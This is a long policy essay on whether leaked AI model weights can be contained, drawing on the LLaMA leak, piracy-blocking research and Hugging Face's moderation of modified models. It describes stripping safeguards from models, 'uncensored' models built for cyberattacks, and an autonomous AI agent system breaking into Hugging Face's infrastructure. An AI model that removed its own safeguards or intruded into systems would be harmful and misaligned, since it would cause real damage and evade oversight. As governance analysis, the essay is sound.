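# What illicit markets suggest about enforcing controls on leaked model weights

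## Leaked model weights and the steps from a copied file to misuse

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. The developer stores them in one or more files, and anyone with those files and a suitable computer can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Leaked weights are those that circulate against the developer's will, because an outsider stole them, an insider passed them on or an authorised recipient shared them.

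The developer cannot recall a leaked file, but people who want to misuse it still depend on the sites that offer the download, the firms that rent out computing power and the payment processors that serve sellers. Governments and companies have put pressure on similar intermediaries in the markets for pirated films, printable gun files, drug ingredients and malware, and much of the evidence on how well such pressure works comes from those markets.

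*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains why security specialists single out the weights. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of collected and processed data and many algorithmic refinements, and the weights are the result of all that investment. Someone who acquires them can, in some cases, use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

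Most users send requests over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can filter or refuse requests and close accounts. None of these controls apply to someone running a copied file. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) discusses weights that developers publish on purpose, but its reasoning also applies to leaks: anyone who holds the weights can get around the safeguards, train the model further to add abilities, and ignore any corrected version the developer releases later.

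*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) uses "open-weight model" to mean one whose weights the developer has published for others to download, run and adapt. A leaked model is technically the same kind of object, but the developer has not given permission to use it. Leaked weights lack the named publisher, licence and willing hosts that an open-weight model has, so the developer can ask a host to remove them and a cautious business has good reason not to build on them.

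Unauthorised access to a hosted model is different from a leak of its weights, although headlines call both a "leak". In April 2026 a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release and had limited to 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group guessed the model's location using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. They got in on the day of the announcement and still had access when the story broke. They were using the model through a vendor's systems, and nothing in the account suggests that they copied the weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

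In "LLMjacking", hackers take over a company's paid access to hosted models and resell it, as Greig (2026) describes in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. In distillation, a rival sends a hosted model huge numbers of requests and trains its own model on the answers, which copies the hosted model's abilities without taking its weights. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale.

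### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered researchers LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Meta reviewed applications case by case, approving people from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories, and its licence excluded commercial use. A week later, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to the entire package appeared on the message board 4chan. The link was to a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there was no central server to shut down. CyberScoop reported that the package spread quickly and that several torrents were soon available. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

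The most detailed record of the first days is a transcript of an interview that a developer who posts as shawwn gave The Verge on 6 March, which he published himself. He began downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. Among the partly downloaded files he found the download link that Meta had sent to the original leaker, and it still worked. Within about half an hour he was experimenting with the model, and he told everyone about the link. Meta closed it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes uploading a full copy to a commercial storage service that charged nothing for downloads, and pointed his download script there. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people got the model this way.

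This account comes from one participant, who was clearly pleased with himself. If it is accurate, Meta's fastest countermeasure lengthened a newcomer's wait from half an hour to most of a day, but only for about an hour and a half.

Meta responded to the leak with takedown requests. The week after the leak, Vice reported that one user's repository was already offline after a request from Meta, and that Clement Delangue, the head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, was cautioning people against uploading the weights. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta sent a notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The notice (Meta, 2023) named shawwn's repository and alleged that all or most of the copies other users had made of it infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. That number overstates the effect because, by shawwn's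 account, his project was a script that fetched the weights from somewhere else. GitHub therefore removed several hundred copies of a download script, more than two weeks after the leak, and could not remove the torrent.

Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. In June two US senators asked the company how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and which takedown notices it had sent (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*). In July Meta openly released a better successor, Llama 2, so anyone who wanted a Meta model could now get one with permission. Within five months of the leak, Meta had lost most of its reason to keep enforcing its controls on LLaMA. This makes the case a poor one for studying enforcement, though it is still good for studying how fast weights spread.

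### Later incidents, and thefts that stay private

The public record since then is patchy. Users reported a leak of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The 2026 incidents that reached the press did not involve the complete weights of a leading model. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers, had two break-ins in October. The company found that the first exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In July, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the system accessed some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its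 site.

Also in July, a security start-up took control of two employee accounts at OpenAI. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, treats that episode as a sign that a hostile state could take whatever it wanted. The episode shows that one company had weak defences, but not that anyone has taken weights. Nobody outside the intelligence services is likely to know whether a state has done so, because a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret.

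A public leak makes model weights available to anyone, whereas a thief who steals them privately keeps the copy. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee considers what might motivate a theft. A state would earn little by selling public access to a stolen model, since the original developer has more chips and lower costs. It might gain a great deal from a model that its developer has not yet released, especially one that speeds up AI research. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft and harm the state's diplomatic relations. An activist who believes that all models should be open might publish them anyway, though Banerjee thinks such a thief is very unlikely.

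Enforcement against a market can work only if the weights pass through one. Users reach a public leak through search engines, hosts and payment processors, but an intelligence agency with its own data centre needs none of them. Wasil and colleagues consider a scenario in which a foreign state steals a powerful model with an insider's help. They conclude that the US government would then have few options beyond negotiating with everyone who holds a copy. A private sale falls between a public leak and theft by a state for its own use. Banerjee imagines other states paying $100 million or more for stolen weights. A deal of that size leaves traces, but it involves so few parties that it resembles arms trafficking more than piracy.

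### From copy to act

A user must complete several steps to cause harm with leaked model weights, and each step requires something that someone else can withhold.

| Step | What the user needs | Who can intervene | Market with comparable experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A way into the developer's or a recipient's systems | The developer, before the leak | None: this is ordinary security |
| Find | A link, or a community that shares links | Search engines, internet providers, courts | Film and music piracy |
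| Download | A host, or other users who share the file | Hosts and storage companies | Piracy, 3D-printed firearm files |
| Run | Enough memory and processing power | Chip makers, cloud companies, police | Drug precursors, malware servers |
| Adapt | Training examples and some computing power | Cloud companies, hosts of modified models | Few close parallels |
| Act | Money, accounts, materials or a vulnerable target | Payment processors, suppliers, owners of the targets | Malware, illicit sales |

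The LLaMA leak gives a rough idea of how hard each step can be. Finding and downloading the weights took minutes to hours. Running the model was harder at first. According to shawwn, early users thought it was poor because the settings in Meta's sample code produced rambling, repetitive text, and it took someone with experience to correct the settings. He said a rented data-centre chip that could hold even the largest version cost about $2 an hour. *Runaway LLaMA* describes users soon running a version on a laptop.

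Adapting a model takes little data or time, which makes it the hardest step for enforcers to stop. Gomes cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. Users hardly needed to remove safeguards from LLaMA. Hawley and Blumenthal compared how it and ChatGPT responded to a request for a note posing as someone's son in need of money. LLaMA wrote the note, while ChatGPT refused.

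The last step is misuse, and the senators' letter, written three months after the leak, describes little of it. The letter mentions automated conversations on Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its makers withdrew because it gave bad answers. Shawwn's explanation was that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack. That was fair for a 2023 model, which could only produce text, but it is much less reassuring for models that can carry out long tasks on their own.

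A user does not have to take every step themselves. If someone else runs a modified model as a paid service, the customer only has to find the service and then act. This makes misuse easier, but it also means the operator has servers, advertising and income that the police can find.

### How to judge a lever

A lever here means a point at which an authority or a company can act. To judge a lever, we need evidence of how large the effect of acting was compared with what would have happened otherwise, how long it lasted, whether users or sellers moved to another source, place or product (displacement), and how much the measure burdened people who were doing nothing wrong.

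Displacement is the easiest of these to get wrong. A court order may cut visits to a blocked site almost to zero while total piracy barely changes, so counting only those visits overstates the order's effect. The opposite mistake is to treat any persistent use as displacement. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The figure shows that some employees break the bans, but not how many the bans stopped, because there is no comparison with firms that had no ban.

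A simple measure combines size and duration:

harm averted = normal rate × proportional reduction × duration

The normal rate is the harm per week or month without the measure, and the reduction should not count harm that is only displaced. Suppose, for illustration, that a leaked model would contribute to ten frauds a month. A measure that cuts this by 30% for two months would prevent 10 × 0.3 × 2 = 6 frauds.

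Nobody knows the normal rate for a new leak, but the formula can still compare two measures against the same leak because the rate cancels out. A raid that suppresses 60% of use for one week is equivalent to 0.6 weeks of complete suppression. A restriction that suppresses 10% for a year is equivalent to 5.2 weeks, nearly nine times as much. Effects also tend to wear off gradually. If the raid's 60% halves every week instead of ending after one week, its total effect is 0.6 ÷ ln 2, or about 0.87 weeks, which is only a couple of days more.

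The formula assumes that harms are numerous and roughly equal, and it counts a postponed harm as averted. It works well enough for fraud or spam, but it can mislead badly where a few users could do catastrophic damage, because a 90% reduction may not stop those users.

### Three views of enforcement after a leak

Many writers regard a leak as final, which is hard to dispute, and conclude that enforcement afterwards is futile. Seger and colleagues write that releasing weights has no "undo" function, and Wasil and colleagues conclude that preparation for a theft should go mostly into preventing it. Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, goes further and expects even prevention to fail. He compares weights with cryptography, with ripped music and films, and above all with the source code of Unix, an operating system that AT&T licensed to universities under severe restrictions.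 Programmers largely ignored them and passed copies around by hand for about twenty years, until the free system Linux made the secret worthless.

Muffett's history can support a different reading. The restrictions failed to contain the code, but access still depended on knowing the right people, and a lawful substitute ended the regime. The claim that nobody can recall a file concerns the copying step. Whether pressure on the later steps reduces use is an empirical question, and researchers have measured this for music piracy, one of Muffett's own examples.

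A more hopeful view is that even a short delay helps, because it gives owners of vulnerable systems time to repair them, hosts time to agree on what to remove, and the developer time to warn whoever is most exposed. The pace of the field strengthens this argument somewhat. If open-weight models reach the same level within a few months, a leak adds danger only until then, and each day of delay shortens that period.

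A 12-hour delay removes only about half a per cent of a 90-day window. A delay of hours is therefore worth pursuing only when somebody has a specific protective task to finish in that time, or when early action stops the file from reaching the people who would copy it onward. The LLaMA case gives little reason to expect the second, since one enthusiast undid Meta's quickest move the same night.

Others would control the hardware that runs the models instead of pursuing copied files. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards channels that nobody audits, and he proposes chips that can attest to what they are running. This approach is attractive because computing power is physical. As Kembery (2024) summarises in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, authorities can detect it, measure it and deny it to people, and very few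 companies produce it.

Kembery also explains why this advantage may shrink. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, or falls sevenfold in two years. Better training algorithms make rival models smaller, though they don't shrink a file that has already leaked. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision, lets people run a model with less memory than its developer intended. How much chip controls could achieve therefore depends on the size of the leaked model and on how many capable machines are already in private hands.

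## Blocking and removing copies: what digital piracy shows

Film and music companies have spent more than two decades trying to stop people from finding and downloading files the companies no longer control. A developer whose model weights have leaked has similar options. Economists have measured several effects of these efforts by comparing records of thousands of people's online activity before and after a site disappeared.

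### How pirated files circulate

A person can share a film without permission by uploading it to a file host, or cyberlocker, which is ordinary cloud storage. The host returns a download link, and the uploader posts the link where others will see it. Hosts earn money from advertising or from users who pay for faster downloads, and some have paid uploaders whose files drew a lot of traffic.

Many viewers find these files through a linking site, a searchable catalogue of links to copies on many hosts. The site itself typically stores no films. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) describes the largest German one, kino.to, which listed about 21,000 films and 106,000 television episodes, with about ten alternative links for each film.

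Peer-to-peer sharing, which is how the LLaMA weights spread, needs no host. In BitTorrent, the best-known system, a torrent is a small file that lets a user's software find other people who have a film. Everyone who downloads also supplies others, so supply grows with demand. People still have to find the torrent, usually through an index site such as The Pirate Bay, which holds torrents but no films.

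When a site is blocked, internet providers stop translating its name into an address, so their customers cannot reach it in the usual way, but every copy stays where it is. Customers can still try another pirate site, a mirror of the blocked site under a new name, or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a request appear to come from another country. In a seizure, the police take the servers and the site's name. Seizing a site that hosts files removes those files and breaks every link to them, whereas seizing a linking site removes only its catalogue. A removal notice is a request that a site delete a particular file or link. None of these measures removes the copies on users' own machines, which keep peer-to-peer networks running.

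### The UK blocks of 2012, 2013 and 2014

British courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block pirate sites in three waves. The first covered only The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site, with a reported 3.7 million users. The second and third covered 19 and 53 video sites. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) treated each wave as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's options at a known moment.

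The data came from a market research company that pays people to let software record their browsing. For the 2014 wave, the data covered the monthly visits of 24,620 individuals between August 2014 and February 2015. For the earlier waves, the company, citing privacy, released only averages for ten groups of users, sorted by how often they had visited the sites before the block. The results for each earlier wave therefore rest on 70 data points (ten groups over seven months).

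The blocks hit the whole country at once, so there was no untouched population to compare with. Danaher and colleagues compared heavier and lighter users instead. Someone who had never visited the blocked sites lost nothing, while someone who went there every day lost a great deal. If the two moved in parallel before the block and diverged just after it, the block is the likely cause. In simplified form, their model for the months after the 2014 block is:

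log(expected visits) = the user's usual level + the change common to everyone + β × the user's earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites

Each type of site has its own estimated β. For paid streaming services it was 0.0104. Each earlier monthly visit to a blocked site was therefore associated with about 1% more visits to paid services afterwards, and ten earlier visits with about 11% more. The rows marked "per earlier visit" below give this figure for the other types of site.

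| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 | 19 | 53 |
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Other torrent sites, per earlier visit | Up 0.2% | Up 0.7%, but heavy users' visits were already rising | Down 1.3% for all other pirate sites, but already falling slightly |
| File hosts, per earlier visit | No clear change | Down 1.4% | Included above |
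| VPN sites, per earlier visit | Up 1.1% | Up 4.5% | No clear change |
| Paid streaming, per earlier visit | No lasting change | Up 1.3% | Up 1.0–1.7% |
| Paid streaming, affected users overall | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

Danaher and colleagues conclude that Pirate Bay users found other routes to the same files after the 2012 block, but their averages show only a small shift to other torrent sites. The heaviest users made about 220 fewer visits a month to The Pirate Bay and only about 22 more to those other sites. Some of the missing visits may have gone to mirrors that the company did not count, and one visit can yield several downloads, so fewer visits do not necessarily mean fewer downloads. But the block may also have reduced piracy more than its reputation suggests.

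The later waves of blocking increased the use of legal services, but only slightly in absolute terms. Affected users averaged 2.4 visits a month to paid streaming sites after the 2014 blocks, so a rise of 7–12% means one extra visit every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues also estimate 44,000 to 60,000 new subscribers, equal to 2–3% of the number Netflix alone added in the UK over the following year.

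The researchers think blocking many sites had a different effect from blocking one because finding and learning to use a replacement takes effort. An unfamiliar site may have bad copies, a confusing layout or malware. Most users of a single blocked site already know another they can use, but fewer do when 19 sites are blocked at once, so a subscription starts to look easier.

A large wave of blocks might instead reduce piracy by convincing people that the authorities are serious. The 2013 results count against this explanation, because visits to unblocked file hosts fell while visits to unblocked torrent sites did not. Frightened users should have cut back on both, whereas losing linking sites would reduce visits only to the hosts they linked to. However, torrent visits among heavy users were already rising before the blocks, so the torrent half of the comparison is unreliable.

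Danaher and colleagues followed users for only three months after each wave, and they accept that the effect could fade as people come to trust new sites. Their research centre at Carnegie Mellon University receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, the Hollywood studios' trade body.

### Closing a host and closing a catalogue

On 19 January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut down Megaupload, a file host that held 25 petabytes (25 million gigabytes) of users' files and accounted for about 4% of the world's internet traffic. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared countries that had used the site to very different degrees. Nearly 17% of Spanish internet users had visited Megaupload or its streaming sister site in the month before the closure, against under 2% of Americans. The paper found that digital film sales and rentals rose more where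 the site had been more popular. It estimated the gain across 12 countries at 6.5–8.5% of the studios' digital revenue over the next 18 weeks, with no clear sign of fading. The same calculation for the following winter, when there was no shutdown, showed no such rise.

Three studios supplied the sales figures, and the study came from the same Carnegie Mellon centre. Even by its figures, few pirates became customers. The closure added between 53,500 and 66,400 sales and rentals a week, while the two sites had about 24 million visitors a month in those countries. That is one extra weekly transaction for every 360 to 450 monthly visitors, although the count excludes DVDs, cinema tickets and all other studios' sales.

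The cinema results were worse for the industry. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017), in *Piracy and box office movie revenues*, found that the closure reduced revenues on average and that only films opening in many cinemas gained. Lauinger, Szydlowski and colleagues (2013), in *Clickonomics*, measured the file hosts themselves and judged that anti-piracy measures had a rather limited overall impact.

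German police had closed kino.to seven months earlier, on 8 June 2011, and the courts later sent six of its managers to prison. Aguiar and colleagues followed 5,000 internet users in Germany and 5,000 each in France, Italy and the UK, where almost nobody used the site. Kino.to had 79% of the German market for pirated streams, but its users' visits to pirate sites fell by only 27%, and visits by Germans as a whole fell by 4.5%. Most of the drop came in the first five weeks, and legal viewing did not rise. A new site, kinoX.to, appeared after four weeks and immediately took 20% of the market. After eight weeks the market was split about evenly between kinoX.to, an older rival and 17 smaller sites, which left the police with no single obvious target.

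People who had never used kino.to but clicked on a news article about its closure also increased their visits to pirate sites, by about 35%. The effect came mainly from articles that named alternative sites or reported that viewers faced no legal risk. The figure is uncertain because the sample included only 100 such people, and some may have opened the article because they were already looking for something to watch. Still, it is plausible that these articles encouraged piracy.

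Danaher and colleagues attribute the different results of closing Megaupload and kino.to to whether the films themselves disappeared. Closing Megaupload took down 25 petabytes of data, which is slow and expensive to replace. The files behind kino.to stayed on other hosts, so a successor only had to rebuild a list of links. Removal notices fit the same pattern. Danaher and colleagues' review of earlier work cites a study by Reimers, which found that e-book sales rose by 15% when a private firm had pirated copies removed and delisted from search engines.

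A Brazilian case fits less well. In November 2015, police closed MegafilmesHD, a linking site with 60 million visits a month, but the films it linked to stayed online. In *From Bootleg to Binge*, also from the Carnegie Mellon centre, Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025) tracked 2,557 Brazilians and found that affected users made 20% more visits to other pirate streaming sites and 6% more to Netflix. Men and professionals were the most likely to move to another pirate site.

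### Later blocks, and how long the effect lasts

Governments now block sites in much larger batches. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports on a 2024 working paper by Danaher, Sivan, Smith and Telang. Visits to legal services rose 8.1% after India blocked 380 sites in December 2019, 3.1% after it blocked another 173 in 2020, and 5.2% after Brazil blocked 174 in 2021. Visits to unblocked pirate sites rose in Brazil but not in India. By then, the film industry's gifts to the research centre had reached about $1 million a year.

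*Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks* (Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira, 2024) used a telecoms company's data on households' internet traffic. According to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*, which covered an earlier draft, BitTorrent users' traffic fell clearly after the blocks and did not noticeably recover. Searches for "VPN" and "proxy" jumped and then subsided. Spending on paid video did not change significantly, and these households watched about two and a half more minutes of television. Some may have switched to pirate streaming, which generates less upload traffic, but others seem to have given up piracy without buying anything instead.

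The studies that found no gain for legal services also covered markets with weak legal alternatives. Netflix had not reached Germany when kino.to closed, and it had been in the UK for only four months when the Pirate Bay block began. Legal streaming was underdeveloped in the country Reis and colleagues studied. By contrast, Netflix was established in Britain by late 2013 and in Brazil by 2015, and closing a single site in Brazil was enough to produce a gain. A good legal alternative therefore explains these results at least as well as the number of blocked sites. The studies cannot separate the two explanations, because blocking waves grew larger in the same years that legal streaming spread.

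None of this evidence covers more than a few months. Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026) reviewed it for the Brussels think tank CEPS in *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation*. They conclude that the practical effects of blocking tend to be limited and short-lived, but that nobody has a reliable estimate of how long they last. Danaher told TorrentFreak that longer studies are difficult because the number of people a panel company can follow shrinks sharply as the period gets longer.

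The harm to bystanders is easier to see. Italy's Piracy Shield requires internet providers to block an address within 30 minutes of a report. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) notes that the system has repeatedly disrupted lawful services, including Google Drive. Marcus and colleagues argue that near-real-time blocking leaves no room for proper safeguards. They add that rights holders request blocks freely because internet companies and users bear the burden.

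### Warnings, lawsuits and cheap legal supply

Peer-to-peer software reveals each participant's internet address to the others, so rights holders can also pursue the people who share files. France built a system around this, known as HADOPI after the agency that ran it. Users received warnings for their first two offences and faced penalties, such as losing their internet connection, for a third.

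Economists disagree about how well the French law worked. A 2014 study by Danaher, Smith, Telang and Chen credited it with raising digital music sales by about 25%. Aguiar and colleagues interpret the evidence from France and from a similar Swedish law as showing a gain that diminished after six months. They also cite work on the French law as evidence that users respond to stricter enforcement by changing how they get files. The review by Danaher and colleagues reports a fading effect only for Sweden, where music sales rose by 36% for six months and returned to normal once enforcement became lax. It also includes McKenzie's study of warning laws in six countries, which found no increase in cinema revenue.

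American record companies went further and threatened individuals with lawsuits in a highly publicised campaign. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in 2006 that people shared fewer files as a result, but most of the music remained available. Reduced sharing helps an industry trying to win back customers, but it is much less useful to someone trying to make a file unobtainable.

Making lawful copies cheap and convenient seems to have done at least as much as enforcement to reduce piracy. Marcus and colleagues report that visits to pirate film sites in the EU, excluding pirate television subscriptions, fell from 2.6 per internet user per month in January 2017 to 0.9 at the end of 2023. They credit better availability and lower prices. In a survey by the EU's intellectual property office, 43% of people who used illegal sources said lower prices might lead them to stop. Stated intentions are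 weak evidence, but people's behaviour also suggests that price and availability matter. Aguiar and colleagues cite Dutch figures in which music piracy fell from 35% to 23% between 2008 and 2012, while video piracy rose from 11% to 18%. The Dutch researchers attributed the difference to how people saw the price and availability of the legal services. Another study cited by Aguiar and colleagues found that piracy of particular titles increased after they disappeared from iTunes.

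### What carries over to model weights

Most of this research measures whether pirates became customers, which is irrelevant to someone worried about misuse. The useful figure is the fall in total illegal use after users have moved to other sites, and the clearest estimate of it is small. In Germany, closing a site with four-fifths of the market and imprisoning its managers reduced total illegal use by an average of 4.5% over the 29 weeks to the end of 2011, equivalent to stopping it completely for about 1.3 weeks.

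Even this probably overstates how well blocking would work against leaked weights, because a film pirate has to find a new copy for every film, while someone who wants a model needs only one download. Suppose, for illustration, that blocking cuts the chance of finding a working copy on any one evening from 50% to 10%. A viewer who spends one evening looking for each film will watch 80% fewer pirated films. Someone who wants a particular model and tries every evening will need ten evenings on average instead of two, but will still have a 96% chance of finding it within a month.

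A single famous file is also easier to find. Linking sites were valuable because they sorted tens of thousands of titles, and Megaupload was hard to replace because it held so many. A leaked model needs no catalogue, and one person with a copy can restore the whole supply by posting a new torrent. The UK mechanism may apply better to modified models, which can exist in many versions of uneven quality, some of which may carry malware. Newcomers need a trusted source to tell these versions apart, so removing the places where people compare them could deter people who can't judge for themselves.

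Those people are worth deterring. Someone who wants to harass a former partner or write a few scam messages may be as casual as the average film pirate and give up as easily. The households in the study by Reis and colleagues suggest that some people stop when there is no good lawful replacement. But Aguiar and colleagues found that kino.to users who already knew other pirate sites moved to them more than those who did not, and anyone able to run a large model is likely to know where else to look.

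Legal alternatives would mostly attract people who were never dangerous. A researcher or hobbyist who downloads leaked weights out of curiosity will usually be happy with a similar open-weight model, as many LLaMA users presumably were once Meta released Llama 2. Someone who wants answers to harmful requests will not be satisfied with a hosted model that refuses them. An equally capable open-weight model would satisfy that person, but if one is available, the leak no longer adds much danger. Giving curious users an alternative might still help a little, because they keep a leaked model's torrent running and work out how to make the model perform well. Nobody has measured this for models.

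Speed is a harder problem, because the LLaMA weights spread within hours and a court order that takes weeks would arrive after most of the people who wanted a copy had one. A system as fast as Italy's might block some of the early downloads, but it would sometimes cut off lawful services that thousands of businesses use. The kino.to articles suggest that blocking can also publicize a leak. People learn that a dangerous model is available when the authorities announce they are blocking it, and may learn where to find it from press coverage.

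Large file sizes help enforcers somewhat. Danaher and Smith note that film piracy lagged behind music piracy because films took longer to transfer, until BitTorrent and similar technology made it convenient in the mid-2000s. Model weights can be far larger than films. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte and takes about 22 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. Fewer people will casually download or share such a file, and a host will notice the storage and traffic it uses. If only a few hosts will carry the file, removing those copies early could slow its spread more than early removal would slow a film's.

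Anyone willing to wait a day can still download a large file, though, and peer-to-peer sharing spreads the bandwidth load over everyone who takes part. Megaupload's servers could have held 25,000 copies of a one-terabyte file. Quantisation can halve the file or shrink it further, usually with some loss of quality. A terabyte also fits on a portable drive, which people can pass from hand to hand without using an internet provider.

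## Removing unwanted models from hosting sites

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) there on 28 February 2026. Thousands hold modified models, usually altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Hugging Face's treatment of these files is the closest available evidence on how a host would deal with a leaked model.

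### Hugging Face's record

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels advertised that their safeguards had been removed. The company's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but it does not ban models without safeguards as a class. Because the policy depends on what a model is designed for, an uploader who removes a model's refusals and states no purpose may be within the rules, even if the model will write malicious code for anyone who asks.

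In early October, Hugging Face removed a modified version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. The uploader had marketed it for offensive cyber operations. Hugging Face left up the uploader's other modified models, including another version of GLM-5.3 that its maker says refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading that one. A GLM-5.3 derivative from a different uploader also stayed up, though its uploader describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claims to have tested its ability to produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

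The purpose test can explain why one uploader lost one version of GLM-5.3 and kept another, since the two had different descriptions. But it doesn't explain why a model still advertised for attacks hasn't been removed. My best guess is that staff, as on most large platforms, act on the files that someone complains about and don't look for similar ones.

The company's record on sexual deepfakes fits that explanation, because its rules there are much clearer. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published in June 2026, found one user hosting more than a dozen files for making fake nude images of political figures. The files were LoRAs, small add-ons that steer an image model towards a particular person or style. All broke the site's ban on sexual content created without explicit consent. Transformer and 404 Media had reported hundreds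 of similar files the year before. Hugging Face removed some, but most of the users Transformer had identified still appeared to have accounts.

Enforcement was also uneven in an older case. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a Hugging Face co-founder took down a model that imitated the Chinese president's singing, partly because political uses broke the terms of separate software. Similar models of Joe Biden's voice stayed up.

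Hugging Face also runs some models on its own site, so visitors can use them without downloading them. The watchdog AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on the site, and seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that only 3% of tools had any moderation. France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to Loupia (2026) in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. In a letter to the company, US senator Hassan (2026) asked how people could report a hosted tool that someone had used to make intimate images of them. Hosts can control these tools more easily than downloadable files, because users have no copy of the model to keep using after the host switches a tool off.

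### How many modified models there are

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories of modified language models on Hugging Face in September 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security firm 10a Labs (2026), found 12,360 repositories related to removing safeguards that were published between January 2024 and early March 2026, about 0.5% of the site. These counts and the 6,500 for July 2026 do not show a trend, because each used different search terms. Sokhansanj's terms included "roleplay", so that count will include some models that nobody altered to remove safeguards. 10a Labs sorted its results with an AI classifier and did not check them against human judgements.

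The labels do reflect a difference in behavior, though. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models, which complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. He also counted 43.1 million downloads of modified models, compared with 38.4 million for one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither figure measures the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times.

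Producers published about 89 newly modified models a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the work appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards. Including repackaged copies, uploads reached 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026, or about 30 to 35 a day. A small team could inspect that many by hand, so the volume of files can't be why Hugging Face applies its policy inconsistently.

Distribution is much more concentrated than production. Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts served 85.8% of downloads, and five served 60.6%. Many of the busiest accounts take models that other people have modified and convert them, mostly by quantisation, into smaller formats that run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs counted 8,164 of these repackaged copies and found that three accounts had published 52% of them. One account runs a semi-automated system and takes requests from the public.

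A host could therefore remove much of the supply by acting against a few accounts, but some of these accounts publish mostly ordinary models. One of the three largest repackagers had published more than 26,000 models, of which 364 were modified. Closing that account would remove the ordinary models too, unless the host instead identified the 364 modified ones and removed only those.

### What survives a removal

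10a Labs argues that removing an original achieves little, because others have repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times. But the number of copies varies widely. One producer's 192 originals account for roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while everyone else's average fewer than two. Some obscure models presumably have no copies, so removing the original would take them off the site, but popular models would remain available as copies.

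One of the three big repackaging accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. The firm says copies of the account's 936 files still exist elsewhere, but it does not report how many it could still find, which would have been a useful test of its argument.

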